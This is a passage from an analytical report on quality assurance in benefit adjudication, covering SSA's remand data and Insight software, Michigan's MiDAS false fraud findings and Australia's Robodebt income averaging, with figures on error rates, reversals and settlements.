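Staff displayed the counts as heat maps, tables in which darker cells mark more common errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one with a row for each reason for remand and a column for each federal district court. Each cell gives the percentage of that court's remands that cited the reason. Other heat maps compared hearing offices, which can help separate local misunderstandings from unclear policy. Staff also need the number of remands, because a court that sends back 40 cases can have the same percentages as one that sends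 back 400.

The Council used the results to press for clearer policy on several issues that had caused many remands, including how judges should weigh medical opinions and claimants' accounts of their symptoms. Staff also made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual. Comparing the Council's remands with those of the courts also showed where SSA and the courts read the same policy differently.

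The analysis also found claimants who had lost on procedural grounds, although the evidence supported an award. Many were too impaired to meet the demands of the hearing process. Staff built a statistical model to find more of these claimants so that SSA could pay them.

When the pattern concerned a particular judge, the Council could order a "focused review", in which experienced analysts examined a set of that judge's decisions. These reviews began in 2011. Data scientists helped choose the judges, usually those two or more standard deviations from the average on some measure. This helps decide whom to look at first, but it can't establish that anything is wrong. If a measure is normally distributed among 1,500 judges, about 68 will always be at least that far from the average. The method also misses any error that all the judges make, because the error shifts the average too.

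The reviewers reported their findings to headquarters, and managers passed them on to the judge. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that skipped some required steps but usually led to an acceptable decision. The remedy was therefore mostly training.

A few patterns went to the inspector general as possible fraud. In Huntington, West Virginia, Judge David Daugherty took more than $600,000 from a lawyer, Eric Conn, and approved over 3,000 claims from Conn's clients. The Council's quality staff spotted the irregular pattern, but their work did not start the criminal investigation. SSA had built random assignment into its case system in 2005 but then switched it off nationally, allegedly because it slowed production. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, SSA has since added controls that stop judges from assigning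 cases to themselves, and an analysis of fiscal year 2019 decisions found no similar scheme.

### How MI Doing and the agreement rate

Judges used to receive monthly figures on how many cases they had decided, but nothing on the quality of their decisions. The Council then introduced a web portal called "How MI Doing" (MI stands for "management information"). Judges could see how many of their decisions had been returned and why, and compare their figures with the averages for their office, their region and the country. The quality figures were updated daily. For each common error, the portal linked to a short guide on avoiding it, then to fuller training material, and then to the text of the law and policy.

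The main quality figure was the "agreement rate", the share of a judge's reviewed decisions that the Council did not remand or reverse for reasons within the judge's control. If the Council sent a case back because of evidence the judge had never seen, the remand didn't count against the judge. The national rate rose from the mid-70s in 2012 to nearly 90 per cent by 2015.

Ray and Sklar credit the new data for this rise, but they had no comparison group because every judge got the portal. SSA was also changing its training and guidance and limiting judges to 960 new cases a year. The agreement rate also depends on how many errors the Council's staff notice. Staff completed an average of about 94 appeals each in fiscal year 2009 and 146 in 2013. If faster reviewers missed more errors, the agreement rate would have risen without any change in the judges' work. Ray and Sklar found that faster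 workers did not generally do worse work, except at extreme speeds, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The agreement rate is also imprecise for an individual judge. If the Council reviews 50 of a judge's decisions in a year and the judge's true agreement rate is 80 per cent, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from about 69 to 91 per cent by chance alone.

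"Agreement" is also a misleading name, as Ray and Sklar acknowledge. The Council checks whether it has a legal basis to review the decision, and does not normally decide afresh whether the claimant is disabled. A judge could keep a high agreement rate despite reaching wrong results, provided they were explained in the approved way, and could have a correct decision sent back because the explanation was poor. More consistent reasoning probably helps claimants, but a rising agreement rate does not prove that more of them got the right decision.

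### Insight

The coded reasons later helped SSA build Insight, software that checks a written decision for about 30 kinds of possible error. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney, proposed it in 2015. Staff read thousands of past decisions and labelled the wording that tended to lead to remands. Insight extracts the findings from a decision, combines them with data from the case system, and applies fixed rules and statistical models. For example, it can compare the claimant's date of birth with an age-related rule cited in the decision. It then displays an alert with links to the doubtful passage and the relevant policy, and a staff member decides whether the problem is real.

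Ray and Sklar say Insight covered more than a third of the issues that lead the Council to remand cases, so it could have missed nearly two-thirds of them. Insight does not read the medical evidence, so if a judge overlooked an important scan, it could fail to flag the decision as long as the text was consistent and followed the expected form.

The best available figures come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The appeals office compared analysts' work with and without Insight in about 50,000 cases during the first five months that all its analysts could use the software.

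| Measure | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' cases returned to them for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Cases also took 4.7 fewer days on average when analysts used Insight, after the office excluded some causes of delay. The first row of the table covers analysts whose recommendations had to be redone, and does not directly measure how often judges' decisions were sent back.

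Analysts chose whether to use the software, which weakens the comparison. Some of the difference could arise because more careful analysts were keener to try it, or because analysts used it on simpler cases. Recording more errors is also an improvement only if the errors are real. A second study of two types of alert found that more than 86 per cent were accurate, but it covered only a small part of what Insight checks and did not measure the errors Insight missed. If the extra errors were real, analysts working without Insight had been overlooking some, which is another reason for caution about the agreement rate.

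There is less evidence about drafts written for judges. SSA introduced Insight at five hearing sites in September 2017 and reached all hearing offices a year later. It could have compared remands from the first five sites with those from offices still waiting for the software, but it mainly tracked how often staff ran Insight and which alerts appeared. The inspector general could not determine whether drafts had improved or remands had fallen. The rollout also began with decisions that gave claimants everything they had asked for. Claimants have little reason to appeal these decisions, so better drafting could not have reduced remands by much.

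The appeals office stopped tracking Insight's performance after the first five months because updating the reports by hand took too much work. It also had not asked SSA's policy department whether the alerts reflected policy correctly. SSA agreed to develop measures of whether Insight was meeting its goals and to have the policy department review the alerts. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remand rates as limited. They include Insight's creator and Ray, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

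### The errors that appeals leave out

Claimants appeal when they lose. Suppose judges wrongly deny 100 claims and wrongly grant another 100. If half of the people who were wrongly denied file appeals, the appeal records will contain 50 wrong denials and no wrong grants. An agency that relied on these records would conclude that its judges were too strict, even though they made as many wrong grants as wrong denials. The most generous judges, including Daugherty, escaped attention for years for this reason.

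The Council had the power to review decisions that nobody had appealed, but rarely used it until October 2010, when it set up a Division of Quality with about 60 analysts. The division sampled favourable decisions and dismissals, including randomly selected favourable decisions that it checked before SSA paid the claimant. In fiscal years 2014 and 2015, these checks covered 1.6 per cent of favourable decisions. For a judge who granted 300 claims a year, that is about five cases, which can contribute to a national estimate but are too few to assess the judge. Reviewers might also miss fraud in those cases, since a decision based on a false medical report can look proper.

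The data appear to have largely excluded people who were wrongly denied benefits and gave up. These people were not in the appeal records, and Ray and Sklar describe the division's sampling as covering favourable decisions and dismissals. To measure wrongful denials, an agency needs a random sample of all denials, including those that were never appealed.

### Judges' independence

Many judges distrusted the new figures. SSA had long rewarded speed, and its earlier attempts to emphasise quality had not lasted. Judges also had reason to worry about how managers might use statistics. Although judges do not receive ordinary performance ratings, in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the removal of one who had decided far fewer cases than his colleagues. That case was about output, but it might have made other judges reluctant to stand out on any measure.

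Many managers believed, wrongly according to Ray and Sklar, that closer scrutiny of judges would violate the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on agency procedure. Members of Congress wanted more oversight. In June 2011 they asked the inspector general to examine SSA's ability to review judges with unusual allowance rates, according to the inspector general's report *SSA's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions*.

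Using allowance rates to select cases for review is easier to defend than using them as a target. A judge who grants 90 per cent of claims may have received unusually strong cases, and reviewers can find that out by reading the files. If managers instead press the judge to move towards the average, some disabled people will lose benefits just to bring the judge's allowance rate closer to normal. Ray and Sklar suggest keeping judges' private notes out of the data. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers could promise not to use automatically collected data about staff in performance evaluations, which might also make staff more willing to record their mistakes accurately.

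### What remains, and what carries over to software

SSA disbanded the original data team after Ray and Sklar left their posts. It had created a central analytics group in 2015, and in 2017 it put data analysis, quality assurance, anti-fraud work and appeals under one deputy commissioner. The appeals office was resuming national sampling by October 2018.

Insight is probably still in use. ACT-IAC, a non-profit organisation that brings together government and the technology industry, describes it in the present tense on a page titled *Insight*, but the page is undated. It is less clear whether judges can still use How MI Doing, which Ray and Sklar described as a working tool in 2019. SSA now calls AI "super intelligence" and publishes an inventory of its AI uses on its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*.

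ACUS included SSA as a case study in *Government by Algorithm* (2020), its survey of how federal agencies use AI. In January 2022 it published Recommendation 2021-10, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, which recommended data analytics and machine learning for quality assurance. Martin and colleagues cite the recommendation as best practice in arguing for continuing evaluation of AI systems. Ray and his co-author Daniel Ho were consultants on the recommendation, so it is not independent evidence that SSA's methods worked.

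An agency that uses automated decisions could adopt the coded reasons almost unchanged, with codes for the rule, data source or notice where the error occurred. It could also fix errors faster than SSA, which had to retrain judges one by one, because programmers can correct a rule once. The agency would still need to correct past cases.

Comparing judges with one another works less well for automated decisions. If one program decides every claim, a faulty rule affects all offices equally, so no office stands out. Staff have to rely on a baseline or a review of randomly sampled claims instead.

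An automated check like Insight can also contain the error it is meant to find. If programmers misread a rule and build that reading into both the decision software and the checking software, the check will pass every resulting wrong decision. The people who write the checks should therefore work from the law itself, and someone responsible for policy should confirm their reading before the agency relies on it.

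## Michigan: a sudden rise in unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The software applied the same shortcuts to every case it handled, whereas a Social Security judge's mistaken shortcut affected only that judge's cases. With MiDAS, the agency could accuse a person of fraud, decide the case and collect the money without any employee reading the file. The agency stopped using it to decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later reversed about 44,000 of the fraud findings from that period.

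### From a mismatch to a penalty

The fullest public account of the process is in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Five claimants had sued officials and companies involved in building MiDAS. The software compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If they did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic messages, or 14 if they used paper.

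If a claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The agency had written the rules as "logic trees", in which each answer leads to another question or to a result, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them.

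Many of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earned each week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, this method assigned her $500 every week, so she appeared to have hidden earnings in the eight weeks when she truthfully reported none. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

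MiDAS also seems to have had a major problem importing data, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent the claimant a list of overpayments and two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither notice explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally. The penalty was twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times the overpayment otherwise. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then requested their tax refunds from the tax authorities. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

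Many people had little chance of replying in time because the software was examining old claims. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted her questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and sent a generic email telling her to check the account. It sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived. The post office returned a later notice, and Davison gave the agency her new address in December 2014. The agency still issued another fraud finding in January without resending the questionnaire. The form did not warn that failing to reply would count as fraud, although the previous version had. Some of the accused never received a questionnaire, according to allegations that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised in another opinion in the case.

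A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software decide. CSG had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find people guilty of fraud.

### Software alone, and software with staff

MiDAS logged each stage of a case and who had moved it forward. The word "batch" beside a stage meant that the software had completed it. Staff opened three fraud cases against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the log shows that the software decided and closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings. In Davison's case, "batch" appeared beside only one stage and staff names beside the rest.

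Staff involvement often made little difference, because staff had to use the same logic trees as MiDAS. If a claimant didn't answer the questionnaire, the result was a fraud finding, whether the software or an employee recorded it. Partly for this reason, the court let the claimants continue their suit without proving that MiDAS alone had decided their cases. To learn how many findings its staff really make, an agency should record whether the employee could have reached a different result. It could also count cases that go from "pending" to "closed" in under a minute.

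### What a dashboard would have shown

The published figures are mostly totals for the whole period, so only part of a monthly dashboard can be reconstructed. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases for fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, or about 2,400 a month. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reports an immediate spike after the launch but gives no earlier figure. The agency could have calculated a baseline from its own records for 2012 and most of 2013, and a jump that was obvious to outsiders would probably have crossed any sensible control limit.

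An alert might not have worried anyone, though, because the state had bought MiDAS partly to find more fraud. Staff would have needed to know how the software reached its findings. The most useful number would have been the share of findings that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, but the published figures don't include it. The dashboard could also have shown findings in which a claimant's weekly wages were identical for a whole quarter, along with returned letters. Staff could also have searched for findings issued before the deadline to reply. The agency sent Mendyk a questionnaire on November 4, 2013, and fraud findings on November 4 and 12, although these may have rested on an earlier questionnaire from 2012.

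Appeals were a clearer warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a graph in the state auditor's report of appeals waiting for a judge. The graph starts in June 2013, before the launch, and peaks at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The backlog included disputes unrelated to fraud. Judges upheld 8 per cent of the agency's fraud findings and 21 per cent of its other decisions. Both rates are low, but the gap should have led someone to read a sample of the fraud cases.

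Only about one fraud case in fourteen had gone through an appeal. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while in 62,784 others the claimant never appealed.

The yearly penalty fund figures below come from *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a paper for the Michigan House of Representatives' fiscal staff. They go back to 2009–10, four years before MiDAS launched. Michigan's fiscal year starts in October, so 2013–14 was the first year of MiDAS.

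| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Year-end balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2011–12 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |

The fund's growth from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, often cited in news reports, is about right but makes the effect of MiDAS look larger than it was. The 2011 balance was low because the state had just spent $32.4 million, and the fund had recovered to $35.1 million before the launch. If revenue had stayed at its 2012–13 level and spending had been the same, the balance would have reached about $102 million by late 2016. The remaining $58 million or so is revenue above the pre-launch level. Some of that came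 from employers, who also pay penalties into the fund, and Gielczyk says the share from wrongly accused claimants is unknown.

Revenue would also have been a slow indicator. It rose by 44 per cent in the year before MiDAS, by 10 per cent in the system's first year and by 62 per cent in its second. As revenue grew, the legislature allowed the fund to be used for more purposes in 2015, including job training. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, called this a perverse incentive to collect as much as possible.

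### Who noticed, and how the state responded

People who represented many claimants seem to have understood the problem before the agency acted, though it isn't clear who noticed first. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their appeals, told FOX 17 after the audit that she and others had been trying to tell the agency about the problem all along. Steve Gray, who ran a law school clinic for unemployment claimants, complained to the US Labor Department in 2015. One bankruptcy lawyer had as many as 30 clients with debts to the agency that year, up from at most one a year before. Claimants also filed two lawsuits in 2015.

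The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the launch. The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) gives the audit's release date as February 2016, but the *Cahoo* opinion dates the audit to June 2015. The Guardian reports that the agency began requiring staff review in the run-up to the audit, so the auditors' work may have prompted the change before they published anything. The agency said it generally agreed with the findings. A second audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

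Stopping the software did not help people who had already been accused of fraud. In WDET's *Levin* (2016), Michigan congressman Sander Levin said that the Labor Department had directed the state to re-examine all of the roughly 60,000 cases and refund the penalties, but that the state was not doing so. Later that year the agency and the department reviewed 22,427 cases. In January 2017 the agency extended the review to cases in which staff had taken part.

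The settlement of *Zynda v. Arwood*, one of the 2015 lawsuits, required the agency to suspend collection of debts from the automated findings and to review those findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the agency would send fraud findings by post as well as email and make sure it could assign wages to particular weeks. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified mismatch.

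### Why the error rates differ

The best-known reversal rate, 93 per cent, comes from the 2016 review of cases that MiDAS had decided without staff involvement. The agency reversed 20,965 of those 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The next figure, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers cases with some staff involvement. The final review, published in August 2017, included both kinds of case but left out those that had gone through an appeal.

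| Cases covered | Number | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings decided on appeal, February 2016 audit | Not given | 8% upheld | FOX 17 |
| Decided by software alone, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% reversed | Michigan Building Trades |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed January to May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% reversed | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| Final review: decided by software alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% reversed | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
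| Final review: referred to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% reversed | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |

The last two rows cover 62,784 cases, of which about 44,000, or 70 per cent, were reversed. This is the best single figure for findings that nobody appealed. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* applies the 93 per cent figure to the whole system, which overstates the error rate that the reviews found.

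The agency's totals also changed without explanation. In May 2017 it counted "more than 20,000" software-only cases and about 28,000 with staff involvement. By August it counted 40,195 software-only cases and 22,589 with staff involvement. It may have moved cases between the groups or added ones it had missed. If the final software-only group contained all 22,427 cases from the first review, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the other software-only cases.

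Staff may have received cases with stronger evidence, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent does not measure how much human review helped. But 44 per cent is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The Michigan League for Public Policy cited that rate to argue that computers alone could not be to blame, which fits the evidence that staff used the same logic trees.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the May 2017 group, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice the Labor Department had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Only 5 per cent of the reversals were cases where the agency had determined that it had not overpaid the claimant. In August the agency said that most people whose findings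 it reversed had received benefits they were not due, but without intending fraud. The agency had still accused them of fraud it could not prove and charged them penalties.

An upheld finding could also be wrong, since the agency was reviewing its own work. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The agency's letter about its new decision came back undelivered. In April 2017, while bankrupt, she signed a court judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, less than the $32,748 the agency had once demanded.

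The 92 per cent of appeals outside the 8 per cent figure included findings that judges modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency, so those claimants were not necessarily all innocent.

### Refunds and the Bauserman settlement

By December 2016 the state had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people. In August 2017 the agency reported more than $20.8 million in refunds from its reviews. Many people whose fraud findings it reversed received nothing because the agency had never collected the penalty. Only 13 per cent of the staff-involved cases reversed by May 2017 led to a refund. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*.

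Some people lost homes or cars while they were without the money, and others went bankrupt. Refunds did not make up for these losses. Claimants sought compensation for them in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in 2015. Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. Carr reports that it covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. By comparison, the agency's final review had concerned 49,910 people.

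### After MiDAS

The agency has since done some of the monitoring it lacked in 2013. *Michigan UIA notification of Integrity Data Hub error* (Feathers, 2024) quotes a letter in which the agency says that its fraud division regularly runs reports on trends and spikes in new fraud investigations, and that the division had recently identified a programming error that opened too many cases. The error involved the Integrity Data Hub, a service that several states use to flag possible fraud, so the agency notified the national association of state workforce agencies. This is the agency's own account, and the quoted part of the letter does not include how many claimants the error affected or how long it took to find.

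MiDAS stayed in use for other work for years after 2015. The agency signed a contract with Deloitte in April 2023 to replace it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). Julia Dale, then the agency's director, had said in WKAR's *UIA names Deloitte to replace current unemployment system* (2022) that the new system would have much stronger reporting and show staff what was happening in real time.

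The first phase of the replacement system, MiUI, opened to employers in February 2026, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA online employer seminars filing quarterly wage reports making payments in MiUI* (2026). The agency launched the full system later that year, after taking the old one offline for a week to transfer its records. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* reports that claimants now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks. This will roughly double the number of confirmations even if nothing else changes, so staff will need new baselines for anything they count per confirmation.

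The shutdown also prevented some people from filing on time. The agency's director, Jason Palmer, said they would face no penalty but might still get a notice saying they were late, and that staff would be "working through that".

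## Australia: debt notices, tribunal rulings and cancelled payments

Like Michigan, Australia's government created false debts by averaging people's wages, but it averaged them over a full year instead of a quarter. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and ended in late 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink, compared the income recipients had reported with their tax records and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. A public inquiry concluded in its July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that averaging as the department used it neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law.

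### How averaging created debts

Centrelink benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year. The department divided that total by 26, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work for the other 13 fortnights of the year and claims a benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

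| While she is on the benefit | Using her actual income | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

She correctly reported no income and received A$6,500 in benefits. Averaging makes it look as though she owes A$5,850. The average would have been accurate if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year have often just lost or found a job. Such changes are also more likely within a year than within a quarter.

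The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 files in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Under Robodebt, the person had to find this evidence, sometimes for a job that had ended years earlier. If the person did not provide it, the department used the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes this as a change in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it accepted before making a decision.

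### A spike that managers wanted

The online version of the scheme started in July 2016, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017), and the department rolled it out widely that September. In the weeks before Christmas, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. That is about as many people each week as it had previously reviewed in a year, though the comparison is rough because the older figure counts reviews by staff rather than notices.

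An increase of about fiftyfold would cross any control limit, but managers would have learned from an alert only that the programme was running as planned. *Robodebt*, an account of the scheme by the Australian Greens, a political party, says the original proposal suggested savings of A$1.5 billion from 867,000 recipients.

Managers needed to know how many notices were wrong. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) cites a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or about 4,000 notices a week. If that figure included only people who had shown that their notice was wrong, the true rate was higher. The department also had reason to expect more errors than before, because its staff had previously chosen the 20,000 strongest cases and most of the additional notices would have rested on weaker evidence.

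Some of the available measures were misleadingly reassuring. Richard Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, examined the scheme as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that he concluded the data matching worked well, that it did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the manual process, and that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". All of this could be true of a system that produced false debts. The matching step had hardly changed, and the calculation could be correct if the person entered the right income for each fortnight. The errors came from what the department did when the person did not enter this information.

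A dashboard should therefore have shown how many debts relied on an average alone. The department could have counted these debts if it had recorded whether each one's fortnightly income figures came from payslips, an employer or the average. It could then have taken a random sample of the averaged debts and asked the employers for the real figures, as its compliance officers used to do.

### Complaints, staff warnings and reviews

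People complained to Centrelink, journalists and the Ombudsman, whose office opened its investigation in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) says that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. According to The Register, the department had known that averaging was risky but used it anyway.

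The department accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which were meant to make the online system more usable, transparent and fair. In a follow-up report in April 2019, about seven months before the scheme collapsed, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying them out. Complaints had led to an investigation, but the resulting recommendations left averaging in place, so the department could make its letters clearer and its website easier to use while still claiming money that people did not owe.

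Officials had also received warnings from their own staff and an outside law firm. In late 2014, before the pilots began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services about false debts she was seeing. In 2018 a law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised. These warnings reached people who could have questioned the scheme, so collecting more data would not have been enough. Nobody required legal objections to be resolved before more notices went out.

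When someone did find old payslips, staff recalculated the debt and often reduced or cancelled it. Under Robodebt, these changes pointed to a problem with the software, because payslips kept disproving estimates based on averages. They can still look harmless on a dashboard, since reversals based on new evidence normally reveal little about the software. To see the pattern, staff would have needed a separate reason code for debts that changed when payslips replaced an average. The total amount by which those debts fell would also have been useful, since a debt reduced from A$5,000 to A$50 would otherwise count as upheld.

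### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People who disagreed with the outcome of an internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many decisions at the tribunal's first level rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the earliest of these decisions in March 2017. He held that the department had to prove a debt, and that an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

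A first-level tribunal decision settled only one case. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not generally publish these decisions, so other people with averaged debts could not easily learn about them. The department could have appealed to the second level, where decisions were normally public and a loss could have threatened all the averaged debts, but it did not appeal against the rulings that rejected averaging. It corrected the debt in question and kept using the same method for everyone else.

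The rulings went to the department that had lost the case, where staff had to decide whether to appeal and then carry out the result. Those staff had no reliable way to pass the rulings to senior lawyers and officials who could stop the scheme. The tribunal also had no clear duty to tell a minister that the same problem kept recurring. The Royal Commission recommended that Social Services set up a system to identify rulings with wider legal importance and send them to its senior lawyers.

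Control limits are of little use for rulings like these. If the tribunal rejected averaging 20 times in a year when the department sent several hundred thousand notices, the overall reversal rate would barely change. But Carney's reasoning applied to every debt that relied on an average, so one ruling was enough to justify an investigation. An agency could give such rulings their own code, as Social Security did with reasons for remand, and send each one to a named lawyer, who would have a fixed time to appeal or have the method changed. If tribunal members disagreed, the agency would have more reason to appeal, since it needs a settled answer before it sends more notices.

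In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. It stopped relying on averages alone the same month, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

### Refunds and settlements

The government settled a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports terms of more than A$720 million for unlawfully claimed debts, A$400 million for unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation, covering 400,000 people. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Legal and administrative costs could bring this to A$548 million.

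TRT World puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion and says the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion. The A$1.76 billion is probably what the department demanded, not what it collected. The Australian Greens describe A$1.7 billion as debts asserted against 453,000 people, and refunds of about A$720 million would be hard to explain if the department had collected the full amount. The A$2.4 billion therefore seems to include debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them, since A$1.76 billion, A$112 million and A$548 million add up to almost exactly that total.

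Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, more than the 400,000 in the settlement, possibly because some debts did not depend on averaging.

According to the Greens, the Royal Commission found that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million instead of producing the promised savings. The 2025 settlement would roughly double that cost. The commission also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

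Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, says the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. Less than eight months later, another department stopped cancelling some jobseekers' payments because the cancellations might have been unlawful.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who receive unemployment payments usually have to meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments or applying for jobs. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who do not meet them. Employment service providers record missed requirements in a computer system run by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), and Services Australia makes the payments. A first failure can lead to a payment suspension, which ends when the person meets the requirement or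 gives a valid reason. After repeated failures, a person can lose part or all of a payment.

DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* describes the most severe of these penalties. Before a person receives any financial penalty, the provider and then Services Australia must assess them as able but unwilling to meet the requirements. Cancellation usually follows the eighth failure without a reasonable excuse. The person must then apply again and gets no payment for four weeks.

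### The law changed, but the software did not

Until April 2022, the law required this penalty. Parliament then changed it so that an official "may" impose the penalty, as DEWR explains in its account of the later review. Officials therefore had to consider whether cancellation was right for the person. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. The officials did not consider whether cancellation was right either, so DEWR had to change both the code and the staff procedure.

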